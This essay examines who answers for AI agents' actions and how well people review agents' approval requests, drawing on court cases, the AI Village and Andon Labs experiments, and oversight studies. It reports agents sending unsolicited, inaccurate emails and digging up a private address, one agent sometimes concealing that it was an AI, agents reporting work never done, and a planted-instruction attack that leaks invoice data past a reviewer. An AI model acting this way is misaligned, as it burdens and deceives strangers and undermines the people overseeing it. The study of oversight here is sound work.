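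Singapore's courts faced an early form of this question in *Quoine v B2C2*. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange two currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader who had profited sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for the trader in 2020. Because the trading program could only follow its programmer's rules, the court considered what he had known when he wrote it, and found that he had not known of any mistake.

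That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes a rule for each price it might accept. An agent may write in its reasoning that a price "must be an error" and then place the order anyway. A supplier that finds this sentence in the logs will say the firm knew about the error, while the firm will say nobody there had read it.

Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says section 10 of UETA lets individuals avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even their own. The rule most clearly helps a person who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with another party's program, provided they report the error promptly and return the goods. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also considers applying it to a shopper whose own agent oversteps, but the wording fits that case less well. The rule offers the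 furniture maker little help when its own agent misreads a catalogue. But when the firm sells through an agent, the rule gives it a good reason to show customers the full order before accepting it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's promise came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. He did so and sent in the death certificate, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, posted elsewhere on the website, did not allow applications after travel.

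Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answers because the chatbot was legally separate from the airline. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the tribunal instead described the chatbot as an interactive component of the airline's website. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or from the chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

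The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its statements were accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The chatbot only gave information and didn't accept an order or change a booking, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether software can commit a company to a contract. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. The decision is still often cited as a ruling on AI agents, and its reasoning applies fairly easily to an agent that tells a supplier Friday will be fine, since the supplier has even less access to the firm's real policy than Moffatt had to the airline's.

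### Recovering the loss from the developer

More recent litigation has dealt with whether a customer's permission is enough when a shop objects to the customer's agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts, and a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026. In its discussion of the ruling, Mondaq lists who pays when an agent buys the wrong product or accepts the wrong terms as a question that is still open. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects that many apparent disputes about whether a contract exists will really be about who acted and whether the principal had authorised the action. A firm with poor logs would have trouble establishing either.

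A business that has to pay its supplier may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service. The terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and often required the user to cover claims arising from its use. A court can refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, but a business can't count on this. The business is more likely to succeed if it negotiated a promise of compensation before buying the agent.

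Approval gates can also weaken the firm's legal position. *Delegating to Machines* treats human confirmation as evidence that the other side reasonably relied on the agent's authority. If one of the firm's buyers approves forty orders without reading them, each supplier can point to a record of that approval. The firm would probably find it harder to blame the agent for those orders than if no employee had seen them.

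### When an agent causes harm

An agent can also hurt people who have no contract with the firm. If the agent emails customers to say that a delivery driver stole their parcels, the driver might sue for defamation or negligence. Several recent laws and guidelines affect who must answer for such harm, or who must prevent it.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
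| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Makes them pay for some harm from defects, even without negligence | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Requires human oversight | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
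| EU AI Act, article 50 | Mainly developers | Requires that people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Firms that choose to follow it | Recommends assigning responsibility to named people | January 2026 |

AB 316 rules out the kind of argument that Air Canada made. The furniture maker could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that its agent had accused the driver on its own initiative. But the law doesn't make the firm automatically liable. The driver would still have to prove his case, and the firm could argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company shared the fault.

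The EU's new directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective agent can claim compensation from its developer without proving negligence. It excludes most of the losses in the hinge example, because companies cannot claim and the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A supplier that loses $5,000 because an agent wrongly cancelled an order would have to rely on contract law or a country's ordinary liability rules.

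The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under article 26, the business using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it on them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table.

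Most agents that run ordinary business operations fall outside the high-risk rules. An agent that chases late deliveries, reorders stock, prices furniture or answers customers isn't high-risk just because it spends money or acts without approval. The high-risk category covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and judging whether a person should get credit. An agent that could bankrupt the furniture maker can therefore fall outside article 14, even though the article may cover one that only ranks applicants for a part-time job.

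The high-risk rules address decisions like a dismissal at Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the shop's agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon's staff prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* adds that Luna had issued several warnings and offered extra training over the previous months.

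Andon's staff raised the question, checked the answer and ended the employment, although headlines described an AI firing a worker. Andon was also the legal employer, so the worker could have sued the company if the dismissal had been unlawful. The case provides little evidence of what an agent would do if nobody reminded it of its own policy, though the lateness might have continued.

Article 50 applies to more ordinary agents. It requires developers to design agents that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Knowing this may make a supplier more careful about relying on an agent's email, but it doesn't let the supplier avoid receiving the email.

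Singapore's voluntary framework goes into more detail about how a firm should organise itself. It recommends dividing responsibility among the managers who set an agent's goals, the teams that build and run it, and the outside companies that supply the model and tools. It also asks firms to define when a person must approve an action. At the furniture maker, the purchasing manager might answer for the agent's spending limit and the IT manager for its access to the mailbox, so that neither assumes the other is monitoring the agent.

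### Three hundred emails and a thank-you note

These rules do little to help someone who loses a few minutes dealing with an agent's email. The best-documented examples of this come from AI Village, a project of the US non-profit Sage. Sage started it in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. It has since added agents and changed the goals many times.

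In autumn 2025, four Claude models in the AI Village project sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) quotes AI Village's own assessment that most of the emails contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody. If all 300 had arrived and each had taken two minutes to read, they would have taken recipients ten hours in total, but no recipient would have lost enough to make a legal claim worthwhile.

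On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Pike's email address wasn't publicly displayed, so the agent got it by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It emailed him six paragraphs of thanks about six minutes after reporting that it had found the address.

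Willison reconstructed these steps from the project's published data. The agent's notes record four checks that the email had gone out, including one that the sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The notes he reproduces don't mention whether Pike would want the email. By then the agent had thanked two other well-known programmers and was choosing a fourth.

Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky. Some readers were angry at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5". The email named AI Village and included a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI. Pike had the kind of information that a disclosure rule would provide, but the message was still unwelcome.

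Adam Binksmith, AI Village's co-creator, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the project had not properly considered the problem. The project changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited emails. Binksmith conceded that it should probably have done so when the agents began writing to organisations, but he thought the emails had wasted very little time. He said the agents needed email accounts because the project was testing real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

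Willison first thought that an instruction was a weak remedy when the project could have disabled the accounts. He then noticed that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could register for free email elsewhere. The security writer Bruce Schneier later received an email that fits this concern, which he reproduces in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10, and said it had set up its own mail server. The email is the only evidence for this, and a person could have written it, but an agent with full control of a server could do what it describes.

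### What Andon's agents cost other people

Andon's café in Stockholm caused similar trouble for the police. Its agent, Mona, applied to them for permission to put tables outside. The online service didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for most official business, so Mona could apply without a person's involvement. Willison notes, from Andon's own account, that the application included a sketch of the site that Mona had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision and approved a later version.

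Mona's mistakes also affected suppliers and employees. When the agent made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona missed the main wholesaler's deadlines five times and made up for it with expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it. The café's accounts would show what it paid for the groceries, but not the barista's early start unless somebody paid extra for it.

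In San Francisco, some job applicants may not have known that an AI was interviewing them. The agent, Luna, held about 20 video interviews with the camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. News Anyway reports that when one applicant said he couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had none. It adds that Luna "did not always conceal her nature", which implies that the agent sometimes did. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. Moneywise quotes him as impressed, "a little jarred and very surprised" after the interview. The applicants Luna rejected had also given up their time, and some may not have known that an AI had turned them down.

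Public records of AI harm tend to omit burdens like these. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) mentions risks to the staff but concludes that "no direct harm has yet occurred". It doesn't mention the suppliers or the police. The monitor's entry on the San Francisco shop, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), does record actual harm, which it classes as economic, reputational or a violation of rights. Time wasted on pointless correspondence doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

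### Willison's demand and Andon's defence

Willison objects to both projects for the same reason. He accepts that agents make mistakes, and thinks AI Village was wrong to focus on the errors in its 300 emails, since even an accurate email would have taken a stranger's time. He thinks a person has to decide whether to contact someone who hasn't asked to be contacted. After reading about the café, he called on experimenters to keep their own staff in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people.

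Binksmith and Andon both defend their projects by pointing to what people can learn from them. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes Binksmith's view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". Andon's founders believe that AI-run businesses are coming whatever they do. In a blog post that appears in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they say they would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Hanna Petersson, of Andon's technical staff, told AFP the company wants to find the ethical questions before such businesses become normal.

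The experiments taught lessons that a simulation probably wouldn't have. Few designers of a simulated café would have thought to include a police permit, or a supplier's reaction to a fourth email marked "EMERGENCY". Because Andon and AI Village publish their agents' failures, other firms can avoid repeating them. A company that used a similar agent for its own purchasing might annoy just as many suppliers without disclosing it.

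But the experimenters could have learned most of these lessons with an approval step in place. The invented sketch was already wrong when Mona attached it, so a staff member who stopped it would have learned the same thing about the agent as the police did. The same applies to the factual errors in AI Village's emails. With an approval step, the experimenters would have lost the recipients' replies and the agents' responses to them. They could still observe some of these exchanges by recruiting volunteers, as Anthropic did when 69 employees let agents trade their belongings. But volunteers behave differently from busy suppliers, so the results would be less realistic.

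Andon's more fundamental objection to Willison's remedy appears in its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, which describes safety from humans in the loop as "a mirage". If reviewers approve whatever they see, an approval rule would slow the agent down without protecting anybody. This is a serious objection to relying on approval to catch subtle errors, but it is weaker against Willison's argument, which is partly about who chose to take up someone's time. Even a careless reviewer can notice that an email is going to a famous programmer who has never heard of the project, and requiring a reviewer to release each message limits how many the agent can send in a day.

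Andon is also more cautious in practice than its slogan suggests. Its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker before acting on it, and during the earlier vending-machine tests a reviewer blocked an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Andon Labs listed "sending inappropriate emails" among the misbehaviour it was monitoring in 2025. In San Francisco, a separate system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can step in through Slack. An alert sent after an email has gone out may prevent the next one, but it comes too late to stop the first.

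Willison's rule is hard to apply literally to a working business, because every order affects a supplier. A hinge supplier wants orders, including those from a customer's software, and by doing business with the furniture maker it has accepted some late changes and the occasional mistake. It hasn't agreed to find the agent's faults for the firm, and it can raise its prices or drop the customer if it has to do so too often. Pike had no such relationship with AI Village, and the police can't refuse to handle an application because the applicant is a nuisance.

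Researchers in other fields also take up strangers' time without asking. Economists have sent employers fictitious job applications to measure discrimination, because employers who knew about the test would change their behaviour. University ethics boards generally require the researchers to show that the question matters, that the burden on each employer is small and that no less intrusive method would work. The thank-you emails would have been hard to justify under the last condition, since the project could have learned what the agents would send by reading their drafts. A study of how suppliers react to an agent's mistakes would be easier to justify if the researchers limited the number of emails and told the suppliers afterwards.

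## How well do people review what agents ask them to approve?

Suppose a company's agents send one employee 400 approval requests a day, for supplier emails, refunds, price changes and small purchases. Opening the email thread, comparing the amount with the order and reading the draft takes about two minutes per request, so 400 requests take more than 13 hours. An eight-hour day with no breaks or other work leaves 72 seconds for each. The employee therefore has to skim the requests or let them queue, or the company has to stop requiring approval for some actions.

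Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation, meaning that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up. Each additional agent makes it worse. It is also hard to notice, because an approval looks the same in the records whether or not anyone read the request. A company can be in this position long before a harmful action gets through.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

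*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what seems to be the largest published test of human approvers. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

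Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped the command. Auto mode, an automated reviewer built into Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
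|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

The human testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands at the start, so fatigue can't be the main cause of the low overall rate. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved everything quickly.

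The study has several limits. The testers had no stake in the code, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage. A developer whose own company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. The task was programming, and most people would find an email to a supplier easier to judge than a shell command. Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to manual approval, and published these results in the announcement that made it the default for most of its subscribers. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped, and a reviewer can easily achieve a high detection rate by blocking too much.

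The comparison is also with an ordinary user who is busy with something else. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, before the results came out, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". A firm could employ a better reviewer, such as a trained person with thirty requests a day and time to read them, but the study provides little evidence of how well that person would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

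All this probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in a well-run office, but the human detection rate would have to be more than six times higher to close it. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Tests on emails, purchases and private data

Two smaller studies come closer to everyday business. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, calendar changes and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version of the test, 34 participants had to approve or reject every action. They approved the unrequested actions in 96 of 238 decisions (40.3 per cent).

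| Action nobody had asked for | Approvals, out of 34 people |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

The phone call does little harm and raises the average approval rate considerably. Without it, the rate is 32 per cent. Some participants may also have noticed the insurance and approved it because they thought it was a good idea.

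These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had more reason to stay alert. More than a third of the requests they saw were out of bounds, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many ordinary ones. Research on tasks such as screening luggage has found that people miss rare items more often than common ones, and bad requests are rare in an office where agents are nearly always right.

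Yan's other two versions showed people fewer prompts, but this didn't make them stricter. When an AI model handled 8 of the 18 actions itself, participants approved 46.1 per cent of the unrequested ones. When participants wrote their own rules in advance, they saw an average of 10.9 prompts and approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions that still reached them. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. The study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much. Still, the results suggest that reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee that people will review them more carefully.

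*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what the approver can see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable, the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

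The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt. The last column of the table multiplies the median time by 400 to give a rough idea of a day's work at that speed.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 400 requests |
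|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 3.7 hours |

Volunteers caught far more unsafe requests when they had the facts. They also rejected slightly more harmless requests, so a little of the improvement may come from general suspicion. Arranging the facts better reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Some requests were unsafe only because of a dependency that ran through several earlier steps,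 and volunteers approved 7 out of 30 of these with either of the two fullest prompts.

At these speeds, one person could review 400 requests in a day. But the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and volunteers rated the two fullest prompts as much more demanding than the short one. Nobody has shown that a person can keep up that pace and accuracy for four hours. Even if they could, they would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

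Hossain and colleagues treat their analysis as exploratory. Neither study tested refunds, and neither involved real money or staff protecting their own employer. A firm has no published figure it can rely on to estimate how well its accounts department would catch a bad refund.

### Reading a 97 per cent approval rate

Companies have much more data on how often people approve agents' requests than on whether they were right to approve them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts (its figure in March 2026 was 93 per cent) and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

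The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review requests. Suppose that 2 of the 400 daily requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer stops both and approves 99.5 per cent. Someone who approves everything unread approves 100 per cent. Someone who rejects 12 requests at random approves 97 per cent, and would stop a harmful one about once every 17 working days. The perfect reviewer's rate falls between those of the two who read nothing. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users became less careful, that the agent's requests improved, or that the software began asking about different things.

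Anthropic contrasts the 97 per cent with the plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39 per cent of the time. Users may well read plans more closely, since a plan sets out work they care about. But they can also reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind about the feature, neither of which involves noticing a danger. A single command gives them much less to disagree with than a plan does. The 39 per cent does at least show that Claude Code's users are willing to refuse requests.

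Approval rates also leave out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule letting some shell commands run this way. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage involving agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports belong in both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script. The sample includes only reports of damage, so it doesn't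 show how many sessions with automatic approval went fine.

A history of approvals is a poor basis for giving an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. For example, a buyer who approves fifty of a purchasing system's emails in a row may simply be tired, and may not want the system to send the rest automatically.

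### Why people miss bad requests

Companies most often attribute poor review to approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core vulnerability. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the only cause.

People review requests poorly partly because they usually want the action to happen. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and police the agent at the same time. The furniture maker's buyer needs hinges by Thursday, and every rejection delays them. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so a buyer who rejects one purchase may get a slightly different request a minute later.

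Automation bias also affects people who are paying attention, and they are more likely to agree with a system's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Suppose the agent proposes buying the replacement hinges for $5,800. A buyer who starts from this proposal may check the quantity and the arithmetic, while one who starts from the problem might phone the original supplier and learn that the hinges are already on a lorry. Experience only partly protects against this bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts also relied too much on AI, especially for work slightly outside their specialty.

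One suggested remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. This would directly counter the bias, but the buyer would then do much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

Missing context is a different problem because approvers can't solve it by paying more attention. An approver who sees only "send report.csv to the auditor" can't tell that the file contains raw invoices. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better when the approval prompt included the user's instructions and the earlier steps. A company can fix some of this fairly easily by adding such context to the prompt. With several agents, though, the relevant steps may be spread across several logs, and reconstructing what happened takes a lot of work.

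Approvers often rely on the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Other users have taken fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. This is risky given how often the shop agents reported work that never happened. An attacker could exploit the same habit. The Singapore Consensus mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Hossain and colleagues designed approval prompts that take the file, recipient and tool from a separate record of what the agent's software did, so the agent can't misdescribe them.

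The slowest cause of poor review is loss of skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A buyer who has approved orders for two years without negotiating one may no longer know what a good price looks like, and a new buyer may never learn.

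The evidence for this is thinner than for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies from other fields, including an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, which is a very different task from approving purchases. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

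Training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, it may reward an agent for whatever gets a tired person to approve quickly, such as a short, confident summary. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop, and it could happen without the developer intending it. Removing approvals from the training data wouldn't be enough to prevent it if the developer still chose between versions of the agent by how rarely users object.

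### When a company doubled its output

Software companies have already had more review requests than their reviewers can handle. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

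Active developers at one company submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

Human review at the company became more cursory, slower and less common at the same time. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from their first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A reviewer who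 approves without comment may have read a good change and had nothing to add, but it seems unlikely that so many more changes suddenly needed no comment.

Individual reviewers seem to have kept doing roughly the same amount of careful review, which covered a smaller share of the work as volume grew. If the volume of pull requests tripled while the share with comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the number with comments still rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout.

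He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may not have been catching serious faults, or the faults may be of a kind that takes longer to appear, such as security holes or code that nobody understands.

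This should give a purchasing department little reassurance. A programmer can run automated tests on a change and reverse it later, but a firm can't take back an insulting email once a supplier has read it. A customer who receives too large a refund may not report it, so the firm's records would look as good as the software company's despite the error. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, and its developers chose how heavily to use the tools.

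Evidence from public AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused most of it.

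Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One company the paper mentions, StrongDM, has given up on human review and instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

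### Measuring the reviewers

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by putting known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many they stop. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of test, and Mitchell and colleagues call the planted items canaries. The furniture maker might plant an invoice with a changed bank account, or a complaint addressed to the wrong supplier. The software must block a planted payment even if a reviewer approves it.

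If nobody is sure of the right answer to a past request, Reid and colleagues suggest first having someone judge it with enough time and resources. The firm can then compare these judgements with what reviewers catch at their normal workload to estimate how much they miss because of that workload.

A test with only a few planted errors can mislead. If a reviewer catches all of ten, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the true miss rate is below about 26 per cent. Catching all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5 per cent. At 400 requests a day, planting 60 errors over 20 working days would add less than 1 per cent to the workload and keep the errors rare enough for the test to resemble ordinary work.

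The result can help the firm decide how much to send each person. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, with different limits for different levels of risk. If requests exceed it, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A person who spends two minutes on each request and reviews for six hours a day can handle 180 requests, so 400 a day would need three people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending everything to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than sending only part of it.

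Between tests, a firm can watch for signs of trouble that take less work to check. A reviewer may spend less time on each request while approving the same share, spend no longer on a complicated order than on a simple one, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these has innocent explanations. For example, an experienced buyer gets faster at routine orders.

All of this amounts to monitoring employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the data for performance reviews. They add that a measure of good reviewing can stop working once it becomes a target. If buyers know that approving requests in under a minute counts against them, they can leave each one open while they do something else.

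Measurement also achieves little if reviewers have no power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool and undo steps that have not yet taken effect. They also need time and support from their managers. An employee who must clear 400 requests by five o'clock and gets complaints whenever an order is late has good reasons to approve a doubtful request, even after noticing the problem.

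## Which actions should wait for a person?

A reviewer who misses most bad requests when checking hundreds of requests might do better with twenty, so the firm has to choose which twenty to send. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common engineering rule that an agent should ask a person when its chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the action costs more than a set budget. The guide counts every email and purchase as irreversible, so an agent that sends 300 emails a day would ask 300 times a day. The rule also doesn't account for whether the reviewer would notice a mistake.

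### Weighing a review against its cost

A better rule is for the agent to ask when

**p × L × d > c**

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss that the firm could not recover later if the wrong action went ahead.
- d is the chance that the reviewer notices the mistake and stops the action.
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay.

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. If the furniture maker's $5,800 order for replacement hinges were wrong, the firm could return them but would lose $1,500 in fees, freight and idle time. If the order has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and the buyer notices half of such mistakes, the review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $1,500 × 0.5 = $15. Two minutes of the buyer's time at $45 an hour cost $1.50, so the agent should ask. For a $40 box of screws with a 1 per cent chance of error and $10 at stake,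 the same review prevents an average loss of five cents, so the agent should order them without asking.

The hinge review is worth much less if the buyer is tired. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If the buyer caught errors at that rate, the review would prevent an average of $1.50 in losses, the same amount it costs.

Without d, the rule is an established result. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that, if the human always gives the right answer, an agent minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L, which is the same as asking when p × L > c. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right.

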